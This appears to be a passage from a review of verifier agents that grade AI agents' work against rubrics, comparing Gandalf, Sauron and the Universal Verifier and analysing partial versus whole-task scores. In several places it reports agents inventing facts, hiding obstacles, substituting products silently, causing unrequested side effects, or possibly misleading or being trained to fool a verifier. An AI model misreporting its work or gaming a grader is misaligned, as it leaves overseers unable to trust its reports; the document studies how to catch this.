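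In reactive verification, the verifier should choose which files to open, which tools to use and in what order, and it should stop when it can give a verdict. Dücker and colleagues apply this principle to all nine capabilities, because two criteria that need the same capability can still require quite different steps.

**Environment alignment.** The verifier should work in the same environment as the graded agent, with the same files, software libraries and tools. It can then open a spreadsheet in its native format and see the formulas. Sharing the environment also makes it easier to move the verifier to a new kind of task, because the tools for that task are already there.

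**Domain guidance.** The criteria leave out some conventions that any professional would take for granted, such as when to show a cost as a negative number. The verifier should receive these conventions in a separate text, written once for a whole set of tasks.

Gandalf, the team's implementation of these principles, starts only after the graded agent has finished. It receives the request, the agent's final message, any guidance and a batch of criteria without their weights. It has a command line and a file editor, and can call the environment's tools. For the memo task, it could write a short program that prints the spreadsheet's formulas and counts the memo's pages. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked. If some verdicts are missing or unreadable, the software requests only those again.

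A verifier with this much freedom could change the work by accident. If the graded agent left an outdated total in the spreadsheet, for example, the verifier might open the file, recalculate it and save it, erasing the error before anyone recorded it. Gandalf therefore works on a temporary copy, under a separate user account with restricted permissions, and its tools cannot alter the agent's work or the data in the environment. In the banking tasks, the tools that look up outside information also return fixed snapshots, presumably so that a later change in a share price can't affect a verdict.

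All 24 banking tasks share one guidance file, which contains banking conventions and advice on inspecting files, but no answers to particular tasks. In the team's tests, the file made Gandalf stricter but did not detectably improve its overall accuracy. Many criteria already state the expected value, so the guidance may have little to add.

Gandalf grades criteria in batches because opening and understanding a large financial model takes effort. A verifier that started over for each of 50 criteria about the same workbook would repeat that effort 50 times. In the main banking comparison, Gandalf split each rubric between two sessions, with about 50 criteria in each. With smaller batches, the verifier can give each criterion more attention but has to repeat more of the work. RewardKit, a verifier that another team developed at about the same time, takes a similar approach, grading the whole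 rubric in one session.

As with Autorubric, Gandalf's access to the trace depends on the setup. For the banking tasks, Dücker and colleagues put a copy of the trace among the files Gandalf could open. In their main comparison, Sanayei and colleagues did not give Gandalf the trace, following what they describe as the verifier's released interface.

### Proving each claim against its source

Gandalf reports the evidence for its verdicts, but no separate check confirms that the report is accurate. A model can misread a cell, or write that it checked a folder when it did not. Sanayei and colleagues designed their verifier, Sauron, to address this problem. It reads the final state and the trace, and accepts a claim as evidence only after checking it against the source.

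They explain it with an example in which a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. Behind that reply are 51 recorded events, and the rubric has 30 criteria. Three of them need different evidence:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000. This needs the final state.
- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total. This needs the trace.
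- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data that the agent retrieved. This needs both.

Before the verifier starts, a smaller model groups criteria that probably share evidence, with at most 12 in a group by default. The Amazon and Chase criteria belong together because both depend on the bank data. The model also writes a short summary of the task with suggestions about where to look, but the summary does not count as evidence.

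Each group then goes to an **investigator**, a model that searches for evidence. The trace and the files stay outside its context (the text that a model takes in at once), and it retrieves small pieces of them through queries. A search returns up to 20 matches by default, and no response can exceed 24,000 characters. For the savings goal, the investigator first finds where the goal is stored and then reads the value, $20,000. For the Amazon criterion, it finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data recorded in the trace, so the report is $685.48 too low. The investigator has already found the Chase lookup, so for that criterion it only has to find where the agent reported the total and confirm that this came after the lookup.

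The investigator submits each finding as an unverified claim, with the type of evidence and the exact location of the source. The **evidence verifier** fetches the source independently. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value of $20,000, a program compares it with the source. If the claim needs interpretation, for example that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases, a separate model call checks whether the source supports it. That call receives only the claim and the cited passage, because the investigator's earlier reasoning might make a weak claim look convincing.

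When a claim fails, the investigator gets it back with a reason and can revise it. For example, a claim that a lookup returned $200 would fail if the trace shows $250, and a claim that the agent emailed the report would fail if the claim's cited source does not exist.

The investigator then proposes a verdict for each criterion and cites the verified claims behind it. The **verdict finalizer** accepts a verdict only if those claims are relevant and support it. The savings goal and the Chase lookup pass, but the Amazon total fails because the two verified figures disagree.

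Criteria with words such as "all" or "none" need extra care. For example, evidence that three regions are correct does not show that all four are. In groups of eight or more criteria, a separate model call checks whether the evidence for such a criterion covers every case. Absence is also hard to prove, because a search without matches may only mean that the investigator searched for the wrong words. A program checks every tool call in the trace to establish that the agent never used a particular tool.

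Each verdict comes with a **receipt**, which lists the reasoning, the verified claims and the locations of their sources. A person who doubts the verdict on the Amazon total can look up both figures without repeating the investigation. An agent could also use the receipt to see what to correct.

The investigator has a limited budget of time, tokens and queries. If the budget runs out, any undecided criterion counts as unmet and is recorded as lacking evidence. Under this cautious rule, Sauron can fail good work because the evidence was hard to find.

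These checks make unsupported claims less likely but don't rule them out. A language model still compares the claims with the passages, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by the graded agent could mislead it. Graders can also agree on the evidence but disagree about what a criterion means. For example, if a criterion asks for "May 22, 2026" and the report says "May 22", they may disagree about whether the report meets it.

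### Working from screenshots

A computer-use agent operates websites and programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. If it shops on a real website, the verifier usually can't inspect the shop's database, so the main evidence is the list of the agent's actions and a screenshot from each step. A long task can produce dozens of screenshots. The verifier may overlook the important one if it reads them all at once, or never see it if it reads only the last few.

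The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks, matches screenshots to criteria. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

The verifier first writes a rubric from the request alone. Here the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon and go through the purchase up to the point where the agent would need the user's permission to continue. The verifier then scores the run from the agent's actions and statements, without any screenshots, and later scores it again with them. A model that sees the screenshots may itself supply support for a claim that the agent made without any basis, and a difference between the two scores can expose this.

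Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. In the face-wash task, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria. The final screenshot scored 0, 6 and 10 on the three criteria. For each criterion, the verifier keeps only the few most relevant screenshots. If two are equally relevant, it prefers the later one, which is more likely to show the current state of the page.

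A model then examines the selected screenshots and writes down what each one shows about its criterion. The verifier uses this evidence to settle the conditional criteria, such as whether the shop had organic blueberries. It also checks the rubric's assumptions. For example, the rubric may depend on a product being available when the screenshots show that the maker has discontinued it.

The verifier scores the rubric again, relying on the screenshots wherever they contradict the agent's statements. In one task, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues treat such contradictions as failures, along with facts the agent invented and pages it needed to check but never opened. They do not penalise every statement that lacks direct proof. For example, an agent may reasonably report that a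 business has no online booking if none of the business's pages show any.

A rubric written in advance cannot list everything an agent might do wrong, so the verifier also searches the run for **side effects** the user did not ask for. One agent, asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, also put the sensor in the shopping cart. No criterion mentioned the cart, but the user was left with an unwanted item in it. In such cases, the verifier adds a penalty to the rubric based on how serious the side effect is.

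Finally, the verifier decides whether the whole task succeeded and lists the agent's errors and the steps at which they happened. Verifying a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, many of them in parallel. To reduce the effect of chance, the verifier can repeat the last scoring steps several times, then take the median of the rubric scores and the majority verdict on the whole task.

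### Process and outcome verdicts

The Universal Verifier gives two results, a process score from the rubric and an outcome verdict on the whole task. Rosset and colleagues use "process" to mean how well the agent carried out the task, which can include criteria about the result. In Sauron's classification, Sanayei and colleagues instead use the word for criteria that need evidence such as the trace.

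An agent that runs into a login wall and reports it can get full marks for execution and still fail the task. The process score deducts points only for things the agent could control, which excludes the wall. The outcome verdict depends on whether the user got what they wanted, so the agent fails if they wanted a product in their shopping cart and it isn't there.

With only a single score, marking the run as a success would wrongly suggest to the user that the task was done, but marking it as a failure would leave a developer unable to distinguish this agent from one that chose the wrong product.

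Similar reasoning applies to sold-out goods, fully booked restaurants and tests that block automated visitors. An agent can still pass on both process and outcome if it gets around the obstacle, such as by finding the same information on another site. If it hides the obstacle or substitutes another product without saying so, it loses process points as well as failing on outcome.

The two results can also differ when the agent is at fault. An unrequested side effect almost always makes the agent fail on outcome but takes away only part of its process score. To turn the process score into a pass or fail, Rosset and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.8, so an agent that makes one serious mistake among many good steps could pass on process and fail on outcome.

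The hardest part is deciding what an agent could control. Rosset and colleagues count giving up after a single failed attempt as the agent's own mistake, yet an agent that reports a login wall and tries nothing else can earn full marks. The verifier often has to judge whether an obstacle was a real barrier or only a reason to try again, and it must do so from screenshots, without being able to try the website itself.

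## How accurate are verifier agents, and where do they go wrong?

To test verifiers, researchers save finished agent runs, each with its files and trace, and have experts judge every criterion. Each verifier then grades the same runs, and the researchers check its verdicts against the experts'.

The experts also make mistakes and disagree with each other. A verifier that disagrees with their labels on 8% of criteria is doing poorly if the experts almost always agree, but is about as good as a person if they disagree with each other that often.

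### Banking tasks

Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench from 24 randomly chosen tasks in *BankerToolBench*, with one agent run per task. Half the runs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from GLM-5, so that the labels would not depend on one model's typical mistakes. Two bankers judged all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements.

Human agreement was lower in the original *BankerToolBench* paper by Lau and colleagues. Bankers agreed with each other on 84.6% of criteria, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.82, and Gandalf's verdicts were 88.2% accurate. BankerVerifierBench uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, so clearer criteria may explain part of the rise in human agreement to 92.1%, but so may different bankers or different agent runs. A verifier with 88% accuracy looks better than a banker when compared with the older agreement figure,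 but worse when compared with the newer one.

The table compares four verifiers, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. OpenClaw is the team's unreleased second dataset, with 396 criteria from personal tasks such as scheduling and messaging. Costs are for grading each dataset once.

| Verifier | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, OpenClaw | Cost, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
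| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Autorubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

On the banking data, F1 on unmet criteria was 0.864 for Gandalf, 0.852 for Archipelago and 0.702 for Agent-as-a-Judge. The small gap between Gandalf and Archipelago could be due to chance, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. Gandalf's error counts imply a kappa of about 0.79 with the final labels, close to the 0.82 between the two bankers.

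Producing the 24 agent runs cost $14.36. Grading them with Gandalf cost less than that, but grading them with any of the other three cost three to six times as much as producing them.

On OpenClaw, F1 was 0.955 for Gandalf, 0.934 for Autorubric, 0.842 for Archipelago and 0.827 for Agent-as-a-Judge. Archipelago wrongly failed about 80 of the 160 met criteria and wrongly passed only 6 unmet ones. It looks at changed files, but many of these criteria concern a sent message or a calendar booking. It probably failed many of them because it could not find the evidence.

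RewardKit, the other verifier that works inside the task's environment, did about as well as Gandalf. Dücker and colleagues ran both on four OpenAI models. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf had a slightly higher F1 (0.892 compared with 0.880), and with the other three models the differences could be due to chance. RewardKit cost 24–44% less than Gandalf, depending on the model. Archipelago with GPT-5.4 had an F1 of only 0.765, at almost three times Gandalf's cost. This suggests that Gandalf and RewardKit get most of their accuracy from being free to open the original files and choose their own checks.

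### Which checks go wrong

The error rates below are for the banking criteria, grouped by what the verifier mainly has to do.

| Type of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | Autorubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a stated figure with its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Confirm that all required parts exist | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Recalculate a figure | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
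| Check dates and sequences | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Check labels and titles | 9.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Check disclosures and the written argument | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Apply accounting rules | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| Trace a value between two places | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Inspect the visual presentation | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

Gandalf makes more than three times as many errors on visual presentation as on figures with a stated source. Opening the finished files barely helped it judge presentation, since Autorubric never saw them and was wrong only slightly more often. Either the models are bad at judging layout, or criteria about appearance are so subjective that any grader would often disagree with the label.

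All four verifiers had difficulty tracing a value between two places. Lau and colleagues name inconsistency between files as one of the main obstacles for the agents too, so verifiers are unusually unreliable at detecting a fault that matters a lot in practice.

### Batches, tools and models

Gandalf's F1 was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session and 0.880 with 16, which cost about two and a half times as much. With 4 criteria per session, F1 was 0.870 and the cost was nearly three times that with 16.

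Dücker and colleagues also switched off Gandalf's written guidance and its tools for looking up company data, separately and together. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, and none of the differences was distinguishable from chance. The lookup tools may have been redundant because the graded agents had already saved the market data they retrieved. Gandalf kept its command line and could still open every file, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of access to the environment. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, which lowered precision by 0.030 and raised recall by 0.024.

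The choice of model had a much larger effect on the kind of errors. These are average counts for one pass over the banking criteria, of which 831 were unmet and 1,633 were met.

| Gandalf's model | F1 | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 37 | 156 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 115 | 111 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.849 | 22 | 266 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has the lowest F1 of the three verifiers, but it also passes the fewest unmet criteria. Gemini 3 Flash passes five times as many. F1 counts wrong passes and wrong failures equally, but someone screening work before it reaches a client would probably prefer GPT-6.1 Sol. It would be close to useless for deciding whether a task meets every criterion, because it fails 16% of the criteria that are met.

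### Personal-assistant tasks and planted faults

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. Two annotators with access to everything, including the trace, agreed on 95% of the 2,586 criteria, and a senior annotator resolved the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. All verifiers in this table ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

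| Verifier | F1, all criteria | F1, process criteria | False passes | False fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.96 | 0.97 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | 0.92 | 0.90 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | 0.92 | 0.88 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | 0.65 | 0.77 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.52 | 0.82 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

Sauron also came first with each of the seven other models the team tried, with an average lead over Gandalf of 0.03.

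Autorubric's 0.65 is far below its 0.934 on OpenClaw. The datasets and models differ, but the main reason is probably that it had no trace here. Agent-as-a-Judge, built for coding tasks, wrongly marked 1,093 criteria as failed.

Gandalf reached 0.90 on process criteria even without the trace. Some actions leave signs in the final state. In other cases, Gandalf may have inferred from the agent's reply that an action took place, which works only if the agent is truthful.

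Sanayei and colleagues edited recorded runs to test how verifiers handle faults in the record. They made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean one, covering 13 kinds of fault. For example, they removed a tool call that a criterion required, added a claim about an action the agent never took, or changed a stored value so that it no longer matched the reported one. A good verifier gives the right verdict on both versions.

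| Verifier | Right on the faulty version | Wrong on the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the trace | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf without the trace | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric with the reply only | 51% | 68% |

Many of these faults appear only in the trace, so a verifier without it has little chance of catching them. It is fairer to compare only the rows with the trace, where Sauron still leads clearly. Its advantage was greatest when the trace and the final state did not match. In one kind of fault, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state. Sauron judged both the clean and faulty versions correctly in every such pair, whereas Gandalf with the trace misjudged clean versions more often than it caught faulty ones.

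This suite favours Sauron's design, since its instructions tell the investigator to compare the trace with the final state. Sauron did worst when a required action happened in the wrong order. Autorubric made no errors on those cases when it had the trace. The researchers also wrote all the faults themselves, so the results don't show how Sauron would perform against an agent that had learned through training to fool it.

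The team then removed parts of Sauron to see which ones matter. Removing the trace lowered its F1 by 0.15 on a mixed set of 860 verdicts. Removing the independent check of each claim against its source lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. So most of the benefit comes from access to the trace, and an evaluator on a tight budget might reasonably skip the claim checks.

Finding an error is harder than giving a verdict on one criterion. TRAIL is a public set of 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors and sorted them into 21 categories. On its 117 traces from general-assistant tasks, Sauron found 73% of the marked locations, compared with 53% for Gandalf and 55% for TRAIL's own judge. It got both the location and the category right for 44% of the errors. On the 31 traces from software tasks, it found 43% of the locations and got both right for 10%. These figures don't show how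 many errors Sauron reported that weren't there, because the scoring doesn't penalise extra locations. Sauron also cost about twice as much as the other two on TRAIL, because ruling out a category of error can mean searching the whole trace.

### Web tasks

CUAVerifierBench, from Rosset and colleagues, tests verifiers that work from screenshots. In-house experts labelled 140 runs of Fara-7B, a small web agent, and outside annotators labelled another 106. Each run has separate human labels for outcome and for process, which here means how well the agent carried out the task.

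The team compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges that don't use a rubric. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge reads the agent's actions and a selection of screenshots. The table covers only outcome labels, and each cell gives the figure for the in-house labels first and the outside labels second.

| Judge and model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Kappa |
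|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

With a newer model, the two older judges passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more of the successful ones. The Universal Verifier still outperformed them when all three used the same model, so its design accounts for much of the difference. It almost never passes a failed run, but it still rejects nearly a third of the successful ones.

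Agreement on process was lower, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.43. People also find process harder to judge. The outside annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. The Universal Verifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but people agree with each other much less here than in banking.

The outside labels are probably the better test, because the developers had tuned the verifier on the in-house runs. Chance also affects agreement, since the kappa for outcome on the in-house runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical instructions.

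Some of the remaining disagreements were human mistakes. After the outside annotators had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the verifier's reasoning, and the annotators then changed about a sixth of their outcome verdicts. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but in one case it had found a real mistake. The task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, and an annotator passed it, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose.

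The older judges can also make agents look better than they are. WebVoyager's judge passed an agent based on GPT-5 on 90.6% of that benchmark's tasks, while the Universal Verifier passed it on 71.0%. On two other benchmarks, the gaps were 13 and 23 percentage points. Since the Universal Verifier marks many successful runs as failures, the true rates may well lie in between.

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could design the verifier. They kept the program's code, deleted about 2,000 lines of instructions for the models, and gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the same design principles the human expert had developed. The expert took three weeks and 32 experiments to reach a kappa of about 0.7 on outcome, while the agent levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day.

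The human expert made larger changes than the agent. After noticing that the verifier marked many runs as failures over trivial matters, the expert wrote a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording for individual cases. But when the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved the verifier further. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so a current one might close more of the gap with the expert.

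### Every team's verifier wins its own test

Each verifier did best in its own developers' tests: Gandalf in those by Dücker and colleagues, Sauron in those by Sanayei and colleagues, and the Universal Verifier in those by Rosset and colleagues. This can happen without bad faith, because a team designs its verifier for the kind of task it knows best, tests it on the same kind of task, and decides how to set up the competing verifiers. Sanayei and colleagues gave Gandalf batches of 16 criteria, its most accurate setting in the banking tests, but they withheld the trace in their main comparison. They also left out RewardKit, which had matched Gandalf for less money.

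For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 agent runs on 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office programs. They used these runs to compare simple judges with and without tools, not to promote a particular verifier. For most tasks, the judge has to decide whether the whole run succeeded.

With tools, F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These values can't be compared directly with the F1 values above because they measure something different. The gains varied a lot by task. GPT-5 mini gained 0.31 on presentation tasks, where it could inspect the finished slides, but only 0.02 on one type of database task. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75, above GPT-5 mini with tools and below DeepSeek-V3.2 with them.

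Verifiers did better with more steps, especially the first few, but higher reasoning effort did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 at medium effort and 0.74 at high effort.

Shi and colleagues did not test Gandalf, Sauron or the Universal Verifier. Their results support giving a judge tools, but do not show which verifier agent is best.

### Misjudged evidence and disputed criteria

A verifier can differ from a human label because it misjudged the evidence or because it read the criterion differently.

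Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the human labels. By their count, 62 were disagreements about how to interpret the criterion. In 48 of these, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. In 34 of the 48, it marked the criterion as failed because of its literal wording or one small part, such as a rounded amount. In the other 14, it counted more kinds of behaviour as forbidden. For example, one criterion penalised any change other than an update to a particular memory file. Sauron counted a note in a second memory file as a violation, but the annotators did not.

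Sauron was sometimes more lenient than the annotators. One criterion required a report to state debt payments of $2,040. The report listed payments of $1,470 and $570. Sauron accepted this because the two add up to the right total, but the annotators wanted the total itself to be stated.

Of the three exceptions, Sauron appears to have run out of budget in two and accepted weak evidence in the third, where it treated a milestone labelled "LLC filed" as support for a claim that someone had filed the company's papers. Sanayei and colleagues classified these cases themselves, and a less sympathetic reviewer might call some of the strict readings errors.

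Better models should keep reducing errors about evidence. On the same criteria, Sauron made 131 errors with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its family in the test, 96 with the mid-sized Terra, and 65 with Sol. Access to the right files and traces also helps.

Disputes over meaning will be harder to remove, because people have them too. Before disagreements were resolved, annotators differed on 5% of the personal-assistant criteria and 8% of the banking criteria. In the web tasks, they disagreed about the outcome of 22 of 106 runs. When two competent people give opposite verdicts, a verifier can't match both, but a better model may learn how most people would read a criterion, much as the human expert's rule about nitpicks made the Universal Verifier more lenient.

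Newer models could make this worse if they read more literally. GPT-6.1 Sol's 266 false fails on the banking data would fit that pattern, although Dücker and colleagues did not sort its errors by cause.

The same problem affects the labels that researchers use to test verifiers. AgentRewardBench is an older set of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, on which human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs labelled as successful and rejected 8. One task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The original annotators may have overlooked this or thought it close enough, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

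An evaluator can prevent some of these disputes by testing the wording on a few real runs before grading begins. The debt criterion, for instance, only needed a rule on whether two separate payments count as a stated total.

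## Why can an agent meet most criteria and still finish few tasks?

We assume that every task has n equally weighted criteria and, for now, that the verifier makes no mistakes. We summarise an agent's results on a benchmark by its mean partial score, m, and the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion, b. Knowing only m narrows the possible values of b, but the range is still very wide when n is large.

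### How far apart the two scores can be

The share of completed tasks can't exceed the mean partial score. A completed task scores 1 and an unfinished one scores at least 0, so

m ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 0 = b

The lower limit comes from counting misses. On average, the agent misses n(1 − m) criteria per task. Every unfinished task has at least one miss, so the share of unfinished tasks can't exceed the average number of misses:

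1 − b ≤ n(1 − m), and therefore b ≥ 1 − n(1 − m)

This is a case of the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several things going wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

An agent with a mean score of 95% on tasks with five criteria, like the memo task, must complete at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% of them. But many rubrics are longer. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. With 27 criteria, the same mean score gives 1 − 27 × 0.05 = −35%, which is not a useful minimum because the share of completed tasks can't be negative. The minimum rises above zero only when the mean score is greater than 1 − 1/27, or about 96.3%. It is 46% at a mean score of 98% and 73% at 99%.

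Unequal weights usually weaken this limit further. If the criterion with the least weight counts for a share v of the score, an unfinished task may lose only v, so b ≥ 1 − (1 − m)/v. In the weighted memo task, page length counts for 1/24 of the score, so an agent could average 95.8% without completing any task, compared with at most 80% under equal weights.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the same lower limit for chains of AI agents in which every component has to work. With four components, that limit is zero unless their average reliability is above 75%. The upper limit is the reliability of the weakest component. The same upper limit applies when a rubric uses the same criteria for every task. If an agent sends the finished memo in only 30% of its tasks, it can't complete more than 30% of them, however good its memos are.

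### If every criterion is a separate gamble

Where b falls between the limits depends on how the misses are spread over the tasks. The simplest assumption is that the agent meets each criterion with the same probability p, regardless of what happens to the others. Its chance of meeting two criteria is then p × p, and its chance of meeting all n is pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 27,

b = 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

This agent meets 95% of the criteria and completes a quarter of the tasks.

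Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for the steps of a long task and solve it for the length. If s is the success rate we want, then pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p

If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it will complete half of its tasks when each task has about 13 criteria at p = 95%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Raising p from 98% to 99% adds one percentage point to the partial score and doubles the number of criteria a task can have for the agent to complete it half the time.

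An agent may be more likely to meet some criteria than others. Suppose the average is still 95%, but the agent meets two of the 27 criteria only half the time and the other 25 about 98.6% of the time. It then completes 0.5² × 0.986²⁵ ≈ 18% of tasks. A recurring weakness, such as forgetting to send the email, therefore reduces the number of completed tasks more than the same number of misses spread evenly across the rubric.

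### Why misses come together

The assumption that an agent meets each criterion independently fits real results very poorly. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean partial score of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on an 82-task version of *OSWORLD 2.0*. If the model met 27 criteria per task independently at that rate, it would complete about one task in 14,000, but it completed 34.7% of the tasks. Independence could produce that figure only if a typical task had three criteria.

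One reason is that some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent meets 99% of the criteria on easy tasks and 91% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The mean is still 95%, but the agent completes 0.99²⁷ ≈ 76% of the easy tasks and 0.91²⁷ ≈ 8% of the hard ones. Overall, it completes 42%, compared with 25% when all tasks are equally hard, because the completion rate rises far more on the easy tasks than it falls on the hard ones. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

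One early error can also make an agent miss several criteria. If an agent copies its figures from the wrong file, the spreadsheet, the totals and the memo may all be wrong. In a purchasing task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, chat messages change the budget and the vendor rules while the agent is working, and an agent that misses a message can get every later decision wrong. Suppose the 27 criteria form nine groups of three, and the agent always meets or misses a whole group. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each group, it completes 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of tasks.

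All the agents in this table have a mean partial score of 95% on tasks with 27 criteria.

| How the misses are spread | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Every task has one or two misses | 0% |
| Two criteria fail half the time and the rest rarely | 18% |
| All criteria are equally likely to fail, independently | 25% |
| Half the tasks are easy and half are hard | 42% |
| Criteria fail in groups of three | 63% |
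| 95% of tasks are perfect and the rest score zero | 95% |

In actual runs, missed criteria often cluster together. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of its runs, and MiniMax M3, a weaker model, scored zero on 45%. If GPT-5.5 met each of 27 criteria independently about half the time, as its mean score would suggest, it would miss all of them about once in 134 million runs. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a benchmark that accepts a response only if it does well enough on every rubric and on a set of checks. Only 12 responses were rejected because of a single low rubric score, and two of the rubrics were never the sole cause of a rejection.

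Language models can also make more mistakes after earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then varied the number of errors in the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering were not affected, so this probably matters less for current agents, though a wrong number already saved in a spreadsheet can still mislead them.

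Separate agents can also fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Their failures were less closely correlated when the second agent used a different model.

Clustering usually raises the share of completed tasks for a given partial score, because the misses fall on the same few tasks and the others have none. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one fails in 9.75% of runs. With the correlation measured in the study, they fail together more often, and the figure drops to 8.33%. But positive correlation between every pair of criteria doesn't guarantee more completed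 tasks. The same paper constructs a case in which every pair of steps is positively correlated and yet 96% of runs contain a failure, compared with 87.5% under independence.

Some scoring rules are designed to add to the clustering. In *Interlock* (2026), a criterion can depend on others, and the agent gets credit for it only if it also gets credit for those. In the memo task, the yearly totals and the growth rate might depend on the regional figures. One wrong regional figure would then make the agent fail three of the five criteria and lower its partial score from 80% to 40%. The agent fails the task either way, so the rule narrows the gap between the partial and whole-task scores by lowering the partial score.

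### The mean score on unfinished tasks

An agent that scores 90% on every task has a mean partial score of 90% but completes none of them. Another agent that completes half its tasks perfectly and scores zero on the rest has a mean of only 50%, even though it finishes more tasks.

A simple formula separates the two patterns. Let u be the mean partial score on unfinished tasks. Completed tasks contribute b × 1 to the overall mean and unfinished ones contribute (1 − b) × u, so

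m = b + (1 − b)u

Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by 1 − b gives

u = (m − b) / (1 − b)

For the first agent, u is (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0. For the second, it is (0.9 − 0)/1 = 0.9.

This calculation needs only published averages. For Claude Opus 5 on the desktop tasks, u is (0.702 − 0.347)/(1 − 0.347) ≈ 54%, so it got about halfway, on average, through the tasks it didn't finish. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, one agent had a mean score of 63.8% and fully passed 55% of its runs. Its u is only 20%, which is closer to the first pattern. The agent may have done more on the failed runs than this suggests, because *Bank-World* sets the score to zero when the agent fails a mandatory requirement.

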